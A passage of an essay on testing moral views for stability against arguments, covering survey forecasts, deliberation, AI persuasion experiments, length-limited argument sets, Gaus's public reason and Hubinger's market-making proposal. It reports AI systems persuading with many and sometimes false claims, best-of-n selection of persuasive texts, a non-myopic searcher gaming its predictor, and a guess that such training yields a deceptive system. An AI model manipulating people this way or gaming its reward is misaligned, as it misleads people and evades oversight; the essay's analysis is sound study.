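Starting from 2010, the method predicted the popularity of 63 moral opinions in 2018 with a typical error of 4.5 percentage points. Assuming no change gave an error of 6.7 points, and extending past trends gave 5.3. (These are square roots of the published mean squared errors.) But people rated the arguments well after 2010, when some of the change had already happened, so a forecast that the researchers registered before the next survey's release is a fairer test. That forecast did less well, with a typical error of 5.4 points across 60 opinions in 2021, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change. Extending past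 trends did just as well as the forecast, which got the direction of change right for 68 percent of the opinions.

Because of the pandemic, that survey had moved from interviews to the web, and its response rate had fallen from 60 percent to 17. Without 14 items connected to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, the forecast got the direction right 76 percent of the time and also beat the trends. Strimling and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight. However, *Global directions of change in moral norms* provides support from other countries. It reports correlations between argument advantage and worldwide change of 0.87 across ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 across fifteen in another. With so few issues, the true correlations could be much higher or lower.

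This is decent evidence that the arguments in circulation push moral opinion in a predictable direction, but much weaker evidence about Ana's reversal rate. A fall of one point in a year could mean that one person in a hundred gave up the view, or that ten gave it up and nine others adopted it. It could even happen without anyone changing their mind, if older people die and younger people with different opinions replace them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* notes that hearing an argument usually doesn't change anyone's opinion. A trend needs only occasional changes, more in one direction than the other.

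Experiments can look at individuals directly. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Strimling's summary in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* is that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuade conservatives. So even with a fixed pool of arguments, Ana's politics will affect her reversal rate.

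They may affect her pool as well. Using two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics are more likely than other liberals to hold liberal moral opinions. Among conservatives, frequent discussion made little difference. One explanation is that liberals mostly hear liberal arguments from their friends, but people with firm opinions may also discuss politics more.

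### A weekend of balanced discussion

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey the same people before and after they hear both sides. They recruit a sample that resembles the public and give everyone a briefing book checked by advisers from different camps. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the original survey again.

In America in One Room, about 500 registered voters tested their views against each other's arguments over a long weekend in Texas in September 2019. One proposal would have required undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Republican support for it fell from about four in five to about two in five, so at least half of the Republicans who initially supported it must have stopped doing so by the end of the weekend.

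That was one of the largest shifts of the event, so it isn't typical. It also concerned a policy, and some of those voters may have changed their minds about its effects rather than about what is fair to immigrants. They had spent days learning what the rest of their group thought, which Chen and colleagues' headcounts suggest can change minds without any argument. Still, people who had heard about immigration for years from the news and their neighbors changed their minds in a few days when the mix of arguments changed. A reversal rate that is low on Ana's feed may be higher after people read a good briefing book, even one with no new arguments.

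### Arguments missing from the record

Testing a view against the arguments people actually raise works only if people have already thought of the important ones. In Aristotle's Greece, a tester who collected the written arguments about slavery would have found very little against it. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rested on force, but he doesn't name them, and almost nothing they wrote survives. Historians usually cite a sermon by Gregory of Nyssa, from about seven centuries later, as the earliest surviving attack on slavery as such. A Greek slaveholder's view could therefore have survived every written argument available to him, even though most people now find it monstrous.

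Enslaved people surely had objections, and some must have shared them with each other, but hardly anyone wrote them down. So the slaveholder had few arguments to test his view against, partly because some didn't exist yet and partly because the people with the most to say had no access to writing. A more careful tester could have fixed the second problem by interviewing the people enslaved in the mines at Laurion. Ana's case has a version of this problem that no interviewer can fix, because chickens can't argue and people have to do it for them.

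A tester can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a sample of arguments has missed. It puts the probability that the next draw is something new at roughly the share of draws that have appeared exactly once. If a tester draws a thousand arguments about meat and 30 of them make a case that no other draw makes, the chance that the next argument will be new is about 3 percent. If 400 of them do, the chance is about 40 percent, and the sample is still far from complete.

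The estimate covers only the arguments already in the pool. It doesn't predict how often people will invent new ones, or how good those will be. The tester could look at how often new arguments appeared in the past, but some questions have had much more attention than others. Views about eating meat have faced centuries of written criticism, while views about the moral status of digital minds have faced a few decades of it at most. I expect passing the test to mean more for a view about eating meat.

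### Loud groups and flooded pools

Suppose ten thousand accounts post about meat, and a hundred of them write half the posts. Those hundred accounts get half the weight if the tester counts posts, but only 1 percent if the tester counts accounts. If the tester wants to estimate which arguments Ana will meet, reducing their weight would make the estimate worse, because those accounts fill her feed. They distort the result only if the tester wants the pool to represent what people in general find worth saying.

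People can also go long periods without discussing an issue. Strimling told Nautilus, a science magazine, that moving public opinion takes both effective arguments and making sure people discuss the question. A view can have a reversal rate near zero for years because nobody brings it up.

Deliberate flooding is more worrying. Imagine a pool of a million texts, of which a thousand would reverse Ana's view, a reversal rate of 0.1 percent. A trade group that wants to call the view stable posts nine million feeble objections to eating meat. If the tester counts texts, the rate drops to 0.01 percent even though Ana hasn't changed. Counting distinct arguments instead of texts would mostly fix this, since the nine million posts probably contain only a few. Dilution doesn't affect the worst-case test, because the thousand effective texts are still there. But an opponent can make Ana fail that test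 by adding just one text that reverses her view.

Counting each speaker once helps only if the tester can tell real people from fake accounts. Admitting only speakers the tester trusts would be a different standard.

### When AI systems write the arguments

So far, most arguments in the pool have been ones people made for their own reasons, with varying skill. AI systems can now write persuasive arguments in any quantity, and there is good evidence that they are more persuasive in text than skilled humans.

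*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the stance, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They compared every change in agreement with a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

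All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second round, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
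|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

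None of the four experiments asked directly for a moral judgment. The policy experiments concern political views, and many political views rest on moral ones. Donations, like meat purchases, can change while opinions stay the same. The averages also don't show how many people reversed their position. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving 13 points, or from a quarter of people moving 52 points while the rest didn't move.

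Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If a reversal has to last half a year to count, a single conversation with an AI may threaten Ana's view much less than the immediate figures suggest.

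The AI seems to have won because it said more. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims a conversation instead of about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of such claims correlated closely with how persuasive the group was, possibly because more claims give a listener more chances to hear one that persuades her. If each claim had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reversing Ana's view, the chance that at least one would do so is 3.6 percent with 37 claims and 1.2 percent with 12. The researchers couldn't rule out other explanations, such as people taking a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

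False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. An invented study about pain in sheep would probably persuade Ana as well as a real one.

In these experiments, operators had only told the AI systems to lead with information. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a system that also drafts many replies and sends the one it predicts will persuade best. Suppose that one argument in a thousand in the old pool would reverse Ana's view, and that half of the new pool comes from a program that writes a thousand arguments like those in the old pool and posts the best. By the best-of-n formula, each of the program's posts has up to a 63 percent chance of reversing her view. The reversal rate of the whole pool then rises from 0.1 percent to as much as 32 percent.

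Tom, who repeats whatever argument he last heard, would now change Ana's mind about half as often as Marta used to after searching through a thousand arguments. A tester who measured him against the new pool would record zero bits of selection pressure, because the program selected the arguments before the tester estimated µ. The 32 percent is an upper limit, since it assumes the program predicts Ana perfectly. But even a program that predicted her poorly would violate the assumption that nobody has optimized a typical argument.

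Campaigners and advertisers have always tested their lines, so some of the arguments in the old pool were also selected for their effect on people. Programs can do this selection with much less effort. A program can reject a thousand drafts for every reader, while a newspaper editor can reject forty submissions to print one.

### Freezing the pool or keeping machines out

One reply is to freeze the pool at some date, such as October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can flood a frozen pool afterward, and two testers can use the same one. If Ana passes against it this year and fails next year, the change must be in her or in how the tester ran the test.

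But a pool of arguments frozen in 2022 loses much of what made real arguments attractive. Over the next five years, Ana will meet new arguments, including some good ones that depend on later discoveries about how chickens feel pain. The frozen pool excludes these along with the bad ones. And if AI-written posts have already changed how Ana thinks about animals, she will bring those changes to the old arguments.

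The other reply is to keep the pool current but admit only arguments written by humans. This is hard to enforce. To keep AI text out of the human side of their conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and made people compose each message live. Testers can't impose those controls on newspapers or private conversations. It's also unclear whether an argument counts as human-written when someone asks an AI for its best argument and then puts it in their own words, as Tom would.

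People also learn from AI. After coaching, the debaters wrote messages 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so this influence may not matter much yet. But a rule about authorship wouldn't cover this influence, and it would exclude a sound argument merely because an AI produced it first.

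I'd run the test on both a frozen pool of arguments and a current one, and publish both rates. Suppose Ana's view has a reversal rate of 0.2 percent on the arguments from 2022 and 6 percent on this year's. The tester can then read the arguments that caused the additional reversals. If most of them cite a real discovery about chickens, Ana has learned something. If they are long strings of claims that nobody can trace, she has a reason to distrust this year's reversals, and perhaps to change what she reads.

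## Testing against all arguments up to a given length

Testing a moral view only against arguments people have made leaves out those nobody has thought of yet. In Aristotle's Greece, these included most of the case against slavery. A tester could instead require the view to survive every possible argument. Philosophers have proposed standards like this, but no one can apply them because they put no limit on the arguments. Limiting the length of the arguments seems like an easy way to fix this.

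### Standards with no limit

In Rawls's ideal, a person considers every principle that might plausibly fit her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the list grows as she works through it. Suppose Ana is considering utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. She hears about the utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from whatever it consumes that utilitarianism implies everyone else should give up everything to feed it. She might amend the principle so that extra pleasure counts for less when a creature already has plenty. But the amended principle faces new objections, which suggest further amendments.

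The arguments also come from other subjects. Whether Ana may eat chicken could depend on what pain is, and therefore on theories in biology and the philosophy of mind, which Rawls's ideal also covers. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this ideal. In practice he compared his theory of justice with a few familiar rivals, which he thought brought him closer to it. This is close to testing a view against the arguments already in circulation.

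The philosopher Crispin Wright defined a more exact standard in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He calls a statement superassertible if someone has, or could get, a justification for asserting it (a "warrant") that would survive any amount of scrutiny and any addition to or improvement in our information. Wright was asking what truth might consist in for different subjects, and he thought that for some, perhaps including morality, it might be superassertibility.

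A statement can be superassertible even if people sometimes lose their justification for it, because only some warrant has to survive. Ana might learn that a respected journal has published a study reporting that chickens suffer terribly, and lose her warrant for saying that eating them is permissible. If she then learns that the journal has withdrawn the study as fraudulent, she has a warrant again. This new warrant takes the study into account, so hearing about the study a second time won't defeat it.

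No finite test can settle whether a statement is superassertible. However many challenges a warrant has survived, the next one might defeat it, and later information might then restore it. Worst-case stability under an unlimited set of arguments is a little easier to test, because a single reversal would at least disprove it.

### What a length limit gives the tester

Suppose the tester allows only texts of up to 100 words, written with the 10,000 most common English words. Each position can hold any of the 10,000 words, so there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, texts of exactly 100 words. Shorter texts add about 0.01 percent to the total. Because the set is finite, someone with unlimited time could try every text on a fresh copy of Ana and find out whether any reverses her view. The set also includes arguments nobody has thought of, as long as they can be written in 100 or fewer of these common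 words.

Nobody has nearly enough time to test all the arguments. If there were one computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and each had tried a trillion texts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tried about 10¹¹⁰ by now. Even a two-word limit allows 10⁸ texts, which would take a person at least 400 years at Christiano's pace of one query every 30 seconds, working forty hours a week.

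A definition that nobody can apply exactly may still be useful if testers can approximate it by sampling or searching. But it must also pick out something they care about, and a length limit probably doesn't.

### A hundred words for whom?

A limit counted in words depends on the language. German has one word for factory farming, *Massentierhaltung*, where English has two. The limit also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 words raises the number of possible 100-word texts from 10⁴⁰⁰ to about 10⁴³⁰. Some arguments that were too long now fit, because they can use a term like "nociception" instead of explaining it. The tester could adjust for vocabulary size by setting the limit in bits. About 1,330 bits would allow 100 words from the smaller vocabulary or 93 from the larger one.

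Shared definitions are harder to adjust for. People often justify eating animals by saying that animals can't reason or talk. Some human beings can't either, because of age or disability, and nobody thinks it's permissible to eat them, so lacking these abilities can't be what makes eating animals permissible. Philosophers call this "the argument from marginal cases." Those five words are enough to raise the argument with someone who has taken a course on it, but Ana's neighbor would need the whole explanation.

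Under a ten-word limit, then, the argument can be used against the student but not against the neighbor. The same limit sets a harder test for someone who has read more, so it is difficult to compare Ana's result with her neighbor's, or with her own after she has studied philosophy for a term.

Algorithmic information theory measures a text by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, which seems to depend less on language. According to a theorem in that field, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the text. That amount is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. It is negligible for a library, but a translator could easily be longer than 1,330 bits, which is less than 170 bytes. The measure is also a poor guide to how much Ana has to read, since a very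 short program can print "eating chicken is wrong" a million times.

Finally, people can get around a limit on the length of each text. Marta could split a long argument into installments, defining terms in the first that she needs in the second. Or she could give Ana nine words of advice, "Read the first chapter of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*." If Ana takes it, she'll read thousands more. So the tester should limit the total that Ana reads during the test and decide whether she may look things up.

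### On average, almost every text is gibberish

The length limit defines a reference set but doesn't assign probabilities to the texts in it. The simplest option is to make every text equally likely, but then nearly every draw is a hundred words of gibberish such as "kettle of seventeen although damp the".

We can estimate how rarely a drawn text makes sense by equating Christiano's 10³⁰ inputs with 38 words of typical English. At that rate, there are about 10⁷⁹ typical English texts of 100 words.

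| Length in words | Possible texts | Typical English texts | Typical English as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁻³² |
| 100 | 10⁴⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁹ | 10⁻³²¹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁹⁰ | 10⁻³²¹⁰ |

If gibberish never changes Ana's mind, her reversal rate at 100 words is at most about 10⁻³²¹, even if every intelligible text would reverse her view. The estimate of 10⁷⁹ intelligible texts is crude, since many odd texts still make sense. But even if it is too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, the rate is at most about 10⁻²²¹.

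So every view passes. Ana would pass if she believed that eating chicken was wrong, and so would someone who changed sides at every new sentence about chickens. The tester could also quickly collect the 58,000 clean draws that are supposed to protect Ana's view against a friend who searches a thousand arguments. But these draws wouldn't protect it, because Marta doesn't choose her arguments from random strings of words.

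Measuring selection pressure in bits doesn't help either. Picking typical English texts at random already applies about 1,070 bits of selection relative to the uniform distribution. Picking the most effective of those texts would add only about 260 more, and everything the tester wants to know, such as whether Tom or Marta is talking, falls within those 260 bits.

A tester could instead weight texts by how likely people are to write them, perhaps using a language model's probabilities. That would remove most of the gibberish, but which arguments count would then depend on the model's training data. The result would therefore resemble a test against the arguments people actually raise, with some new combinations added, and the length limit would have little effect.

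### In the worst case, one text is enough

The worst-case test needs no probabilities, and gibberish doesn't affect the result because the tester looks only at the most effective text. But the set contains every text up to the length limit, including lies and threats. Ana might well give up her view if she read the false eleven-word sentence "Scientists have shown that chickens feel more pain than people do" in a newspaper she trusts.

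She wouldn't be reasoning badly, because her view depends partly on what chickens feel and she has received a believable report about it. Anyone whose moral view depends on a fact can be misled by a convincing lie about that fact, but a view about chicken that ignored what chickens are like would be no better. Ana's stubborn brother Luis is the hearer most likely to pass the test.

The tester could try to protect Ana from lies by making her view conditional on the facts, as in "if chickens feel no more pain than most scientists now believe, it is permissible to eat them." The eleven-word report wouldn't change this view, though it's less clear that Ana ever held it. Other texts might still reverse it without giving her any reason to change her mind. One might use flattery or a frightening story about her own dog, and another might change her view for reasons that neither she nor the tester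 could explain.

With 10⁴⁰⁰ texts, it would be surprising if none of them reversed a hearer's view. Yudkowsky's argument about a trillion-bit space of minds also applies to texts, since a claim about all of them has 10⁴⁰⁰ chances to be false. If each of the 10⁷⁹ typical English texts had an independent probability of reversing Ana's view, that probability would have to be below about 10⁻⁷⁹ for her to have a good chance of passing. The texts aren't independent, so this isn't a proof, and Luis is a counterexample. But it is a strong reason to expect that a hearer who listens to what people tell her will fail.

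A short limit can make matters worse by excluding the reply to a false claim. The false report takes eleven words, but explaining who invented it and what researchers have found about pain in chickens might take three hundred, so a test with a 100-word cap would include the report without the full correction.

The tester could include only texts that give Ana a good reason to change her mind, but this would require a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. It would also test the view against the arguments an idealized Ana would accept, and the length limit would matter much less.

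### Raising the limit

Every text that fits within 100 words also fits within 200, so raising the limit adds texts and never removes any. If Ana's view is unstable at 100 words, it is unstable at every higher limit, because the test still includes the text that reversed it. So as the limit rises, the worst-case verdict can change only once, from stable to unstable.

A view passes this test if the length limit is below the length of the shortest text that would reverse it, and fails otherwise. For most purposes, the length of that text is more informative than whether the view passes. A tester can report that the shortest text known to reverse Ana's view has 60 words, and anyone who finds a shorter one can improve on that figure. But finding a 60-word text only shows that the shortest one has at most 60 words. To prove that it is longer than some limit, the tester has to try every text up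 to that limit, which would take a person centuries even for a limit of two words.

Average-case verdicts, by contrast, can move in either direction as the length limit rises. Suppose Ana is equally likely to hear each argument in a pool of ten short ones, and one of them would reverse her view. The reversal rate is 10 percent. If a higher limit adds ninety longer arguments, three of which would reverse her view, the rate falls to 4 percent. Raising the limit again could increase it.

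A limit of a hundred words, about the length of a social media post, or ten thousand, a long essay, could suit a particular purpose, but neither has any special status in ethics. The best candidate for a natural limit is probably the most a person could read in a lifetime, since Ana can't be persuaded by an ending she never reaches. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for sixty years, that is about 2.6 billion words. But almost no one who listens to arguments would pass a worst-case test that long, so the result would be known in advance.

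### Limiting effort instead of length

Another way to make the task finite is to limit how much thinking the hearer has to do, measured in time. This avoids some of the problems with counting words, because an hour's limit is the same in German and English, and a dense page of philosophy takes up more of the hour than a page of anecdote.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus set a limit of this kind in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), where he asked when people may demand that others obey a moral rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains, he thought each person must have sufficient reason, from her own starting point, to accept the rule, even if it is correct. People may refuse a rule out of laziness or confusion, so what they accept today is a poor guide to their reasons. Gaus therefore imagined moderately idealized versions of them, who believe what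 the real people would be justified in believing after some good reasoning.

*Public justification and the reactive attitudes* (Taylor 2018) sets out Gaus's definition of a sufficient reason. A person has a sufficient reason if she reached it by following the norms of good reasoning and a "respectable amount" of reasoning would not turn up a defeater, which is a consideration that cancels the reason's support. If a respectable amount of reasoning would include watching the farm footage that Ana avoids, and what she saw would defeat her reason for thinking it permissible to eat chicken, then on Gaus's account that reason isn't sufficient now, whatever she believes.

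Defeaters can themselves have defeaters. Suppose Ana thinks eating chicken is fine because chickens suffer very little. She reads about an experiment in which lame chickens preferred feed containing a painkiller, and she loses her reason. Then she learns that a second laboratory repeated the experiment and found no such preference, so she regains it. Finally, she discovers that the second laboratory's birds were hardly lame, and she loses it again.

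Whether Ana has a sufficient reason therefore depends on where she stops. More effort can change this verdict any number of times, whereas a longer word limit can change a worst-case verdict only once. Wright's definition addresses the problem by requiring a warrant that nothing further would defeat, but Ana can't use it to determine when she has one.

In *Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in The Order of Public Reason*, Baccarini (2013) warns that if Ana must check for defeaters of defeaters, and then for slightly less accessible ones, Gaus's view may end up requiring her to be fully rational. Gaus stops the regress by appealing to the reasoning of a normal conscientious person. People who think harder can share their conclusions, so Ana may rely on a veterinarian's without repeating the work, if she has reason to trust the veterinarian.

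Gaus accepts that the standard is somewhat vague and says that what is adequate depends on the context. In a master's thesis on Gaus's theory, Iverson gives the example that five minutes might be enough to choose a restaurant but would be far too little to decide whether to buy a house.

Some philosophers think Gaus should require full rationality, which one of them, Steven Wall, describes as awareness and appreciation of every evaluative consideration that bears on the case. Gaus replies that this wouldn't produce a single answer, because people begin with different beliefs, and even one person could reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she revised hers. Baccarini is less sure. He mentions work by Keith Lehrer showing that people's opinions can converge if they keep adjusting them toward one another's and everyone gives everyone else's some weight. The opinion they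 converge on can still be mistaken.

### Who decides what is respectable?

Baccarini mainly objects that the stopping point leaves unclear how much reasoning Gaus can demand. He quotes the political theorist J. Donald Moon, who thinks that a little idealization leads to more. With enough time and good arguments, a man might take a doctorate in political theory and come to see his belief in God, or in the free market, as a childish fantasy. If that possibility counts against the reasons he has now, the theory is no longer about the actual man, whose commitments were the point of asking what reasons he has.

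Enoch (2013), in *The disorder of public reason*, attacks the theory on wider grounds. One of his objections, as Baccarini reports it, is about outsiders telling people that their own values commit them to something they reject. A religious community might reasonably feel insulted by this, since it implies that its members haven't given respectable thought to what they value most. Ana could make the same complaint about a tester who told her that she would give up chicken if she had thought about it properly.

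Neither objection shows that every stopping point is arbitrary, and Baccarini objects only that this one is unclear. But both suggest that choosing a stopping point involves moral judgments. "Conscientious" is a moral term. An animal rights campaigner would probably say that a conscientious person visits a broiler shed before deciding whether to eat chicken, while a poultry farmer might say that she only needs to read the label. A tester who adopts either standard has already taken a position on how much the chickens matter.

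Taylor gives a harsher example. Some SS officers may have been conscientious in their own way, and might still have thought, after enough good reasoning, that they had no sufficient reason to obey rules against what they did. Yet people rightly resent them. Taylor uses this example against Gaus's claim that resentment is appropriate only toward people who had sufficient reason to follow the rule they broke. The example also means that a moral view isn't decent just because it survives a respectable amount of reasoning.

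### Gaus's reply

Gaus thinks that moral practice, not the philosopher, determines how much reasoning is required. In *Précis*, his summary of the book, he says that people already presuppose some adequate standard of deliberation when they attribute reasons to one another. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) replies to Baccarini and ties the standard to what a society expects of people in different positions. Deliberation that was enough for a German bus driver in 1939 would not have been enough for a government minister, because people expect political leaders to think far more carefully.

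Gaus uses this to answer Baccarini's example of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Baccarini says that we blame Goebbels even though our moral reasons may have had no place among his values. Gaus doubts that Goebbels ever did the reasoning his office required, and points out that Nazism openly preferred myth and will over reason. Bláhová (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes, Moral Autonomy, and Rationalized Evil in Gerald Gaus’s Theory*, also defends Gaus, arguing that Goebbels lacked capacities the theory requires. These replies may be right about Goebbels, but they don't rule out a careful reasoner who starts from terrible values and keeps them.

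Gaus claims only that his standard gives people a question to argue about, not that it will end their disagreement. His example is a couple who refuse medical treatment for their child on religious grounds. Two people can agree that what matters is what the parents would conclude if they reasoned with the expected care, and still disagree about what that conclusion would be.

His reply is fairly convincing for his own purpose, deciding whether to blame Ana, because it makes sense to ask whether she thought as carefully as people could fairly expect of her. It's less convincing as a test of whether her view is stable, because those expectations can be low for bad reasons. Few people expect anyone to deliberate for long about a chicken sandwich, perhaps partly because most people eat chicken. Baccarini and Gaus agree that it would be wrong to blame an ancient Athenian for owning slaves if good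 use of his reason couldn't have shown him that slavery was wrong. By that standard, the slaveholder could have done all the reasoning his society expected and kept his view.

Besch (2019) suggests another way to decide how far to idealize people. Actual people should still be able to reject a view, and others should recognize their rejection as authoritative. For Ana, this would mean that the tester couldn't overrule her answer just by predicting what she would say after ten more years of study. That protects her from the insult Enoch describes, but it also protects her answer if she has stopped thinking too early.

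A tester could let the required effort vary, as Gaus does, but set it by the decision at stake instead of by the person's role and what the neighbors expect. If Ana is choosing dinner, an evening's thought is plenty. If a government wants to base a law on her view, and its successors can't repeal that law, months of study would be more reasonable. MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate apply the same principle to choices that would bind everyone for good. Because further defeaters can reverse Ana's answer repeatedly, the tester should ask for her view after one hour, ten hours and a hundred, and see whether it is still changing.

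## Searching for the argument that would change a mind

Nobody can read 10⁴⁰⁰ texts, but finding one that would change Ana's mind doesn't require reading them all. Marta skips nearly all of them because she knows Ana and can guess what might move her. A program with a good model of Ana could search the same way, much faster. If a capable program searched hard and found nothing, that would be some evidence that Ana's view survives even the arguments nobody has made yet.

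Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes such a search in *AI safety via market making* (2020). He wanted to train an AI system to answer questions as a person would after seeing all the relevant information, not to test moral views. But if a system could answer Ana's question about chicken this way, a tester could compare its answer with the one she gives now.

### How market making works

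The procedure needs a hearer and two language models. One model, the predictor, estimates how confident the hearer will be at the end. The other, the searcher, writes texts meant to upset that estimate. For Ana's view, it goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and estimates how confident Ana will finally be that eating chicken is permissible.
2. The searcher reads the estimate and writes the text that it expects to leave Ana furthest from it, in either direction.
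3. The predictor reads the text and makes a new estimate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimate stops moving. Ana then reads all the texts and says how confident she is.

Training rewards the predictor for coming close to Ana's final answer and the searcher for how far each text moves the predictor's estimate. After training on many questions, the developers keep the predictor and discard the searcher.

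The name comes from prediction markets. One share would pay Ana's final confidence in cents, and an opposite share would pay the rest of the dollar. If the first costs 90 cents, the second costs 10. A trader with $1 who knows an argument that will lower Ana's confidence to 60 percent can buy ten of the opposite shares and show her the argument. Each share is then worth 40 cents, so the trader makes a profit of $3. With an argument that would raise her confidence to 95 percent, the trader would spend the dollar on the first kind of share and make about 6 cents. Either way, the profit grows with the distance between the price and Ana's new confidence. If the price doesn't change while traders can make these trades, presumably none of them has an argument that would move her much.

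### Four rounds with Ana

Here is how the loop might go with a predictor that is still learning. The numbers are invented.

| Round | Estimate before | What the searcher writes | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | A description of an ordinary broiler shed | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | An argument that one shopper can't affect how many chickens a farm raises | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | An explanation that shops order by the crate, so one purchase sometimes triggers a whole extra order | 61% |
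| 4 | 61% | A reminder that meat has made her uneasy before | 60% |

By the fourth round, the searcher's best text moves the estimate by one point, and the loop stops. Ana reads the four texts and says she is 60 percent confident.

The predictor's opening estimate was off by 30 points, and training corrects for this. On similar questions, it will start nearer to 60 percent, and the text about the broiler shed will barely change its estimate, which already accounts for Ana hearing about broiler sheds. A perfectly trained predictor would start at 60 percent, and nothing the searcher wrote would change that.

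This is also Hubinger's main protection against bad arguments. Suppose Ana would believe an invented study only until she read the correction. A well-trained predictor accounts for the correction, so its prediction hardly changes and the searcher gains nothing by inventing the study.

The loop doesn't show whether Ana's original view was stable. Her confidence fell from 90 percent to 60, and whether that counts as a reversal depends on the threshold the tester chose beforehand. The estimate stopped moving at 60 percent, so the opinion the searcher couldn't shift is this weaker one.

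Hubinger says the searcher must be "myopic", optimizing only the reward for its current text. A searcher that planned ahead could exploit a half-trained predictor. It might first lower the estimate from 90 percent to 20 with a misleading text, then raise it to 60 with the correction. It would be rewarded for 110 points of movement, while one honest text would have moved the estimate only 30. Katja Grace's older proposal, to pay a liar whenever their information changes your mind, has a similar weakness. Christiano gave up on it because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to earn more.

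### Why Hubinger calls it a sort of reflective equilibrium

If the estimate has settled, then in the ideal case it equals what Ana would believe after hearing all possible arguments for and against. Hubinger calls this "a sort of reflective equilibrium", meaning a final state rather than the present coherence that Rawls described. The searcher will point out a conflict between Ana's verdicts on chicken and on kicking dogs only if doing so would change the estimate, and nobody separately checks whether the two verdicts fit together.

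The hearer's view may also never settle. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, points out in the discussion below the post that for every answer there might be some text that moves the hearer to a different one. If Ana sides with whoever spoke last, the searcher can push her back and forth forever. A tester should report that as instability and not keep adding rounds until the estimate happens to stop changing.

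### A stable view or a weak searcher

Hubinger's market analogy refers to all possible arguments, but elsewhere in the post he says more carefully that the equilibrium is relative to the arguments the searcher can present. So an argument doesn't affect the result if the searcher can't think of it or can't fit it into the space allowed.

Suppose the loop runs again with a much worse searcher, one that has never come across a description of a broiler shed. It tries a few remarks about cholesterol, the estimate falls from 90 percent to 89, and the loop stops. Ana's view now looks stable, although she hasn't changed.

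How much a failed search shows depends on how often the searcher succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the tester starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a reversing text exists. If the searcher finds such a text 40 percent of the time when there is one, a failed search lowers that probability only to 37.5 percent. If the searcher succeeds 95 percent of the time, a failed search lowers it to about 5 percent.

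To estimate that success rate, the tester can try the searcher on hearers who are known to be persuadable, which is easiest with language models. The tester finds ten models that abandon a view after reading a particular text, resets them, and counts how many the searcher can reverse without seeing those texts. The count will probably overstate the success rate, since somebody has already found these arguments and the hardest ones to find may be of a different kind. Still, if the searcher reverses only two of the ten, its failure to change Ana's mind is very weak evidence that her view is stable. The tester can also give the searcher more time, which increases its selection pressure, and see whether the estimate starts changing again.

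The predictor may also be a source of error. One commenter asks how it would handle a question that takes far longer to settle than any in training. For example, an educated person in 1690 might have been asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea, and people are still confused about that after centuries of argument. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn to report the hearer's opinion at that point, which might depend mostly on her background and temperament. Hubinger replies that he would stop only when the estimate converged. He adds that nobody can say how the predictor would behave on a question that takes longer than any it was trained on. He guesses that current methods, scaled up, would produce a system that tries to deceive the person asking.

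Other commenters worry about texts that make the hearer stop listening. A text might persuade Ana and also persuade her not to read anything else, or it might frighten her into leaving the room. The estimate would then not change, just as it would not change for her brother Luis, who never listened.

### Persuasive arguments and relevant ones

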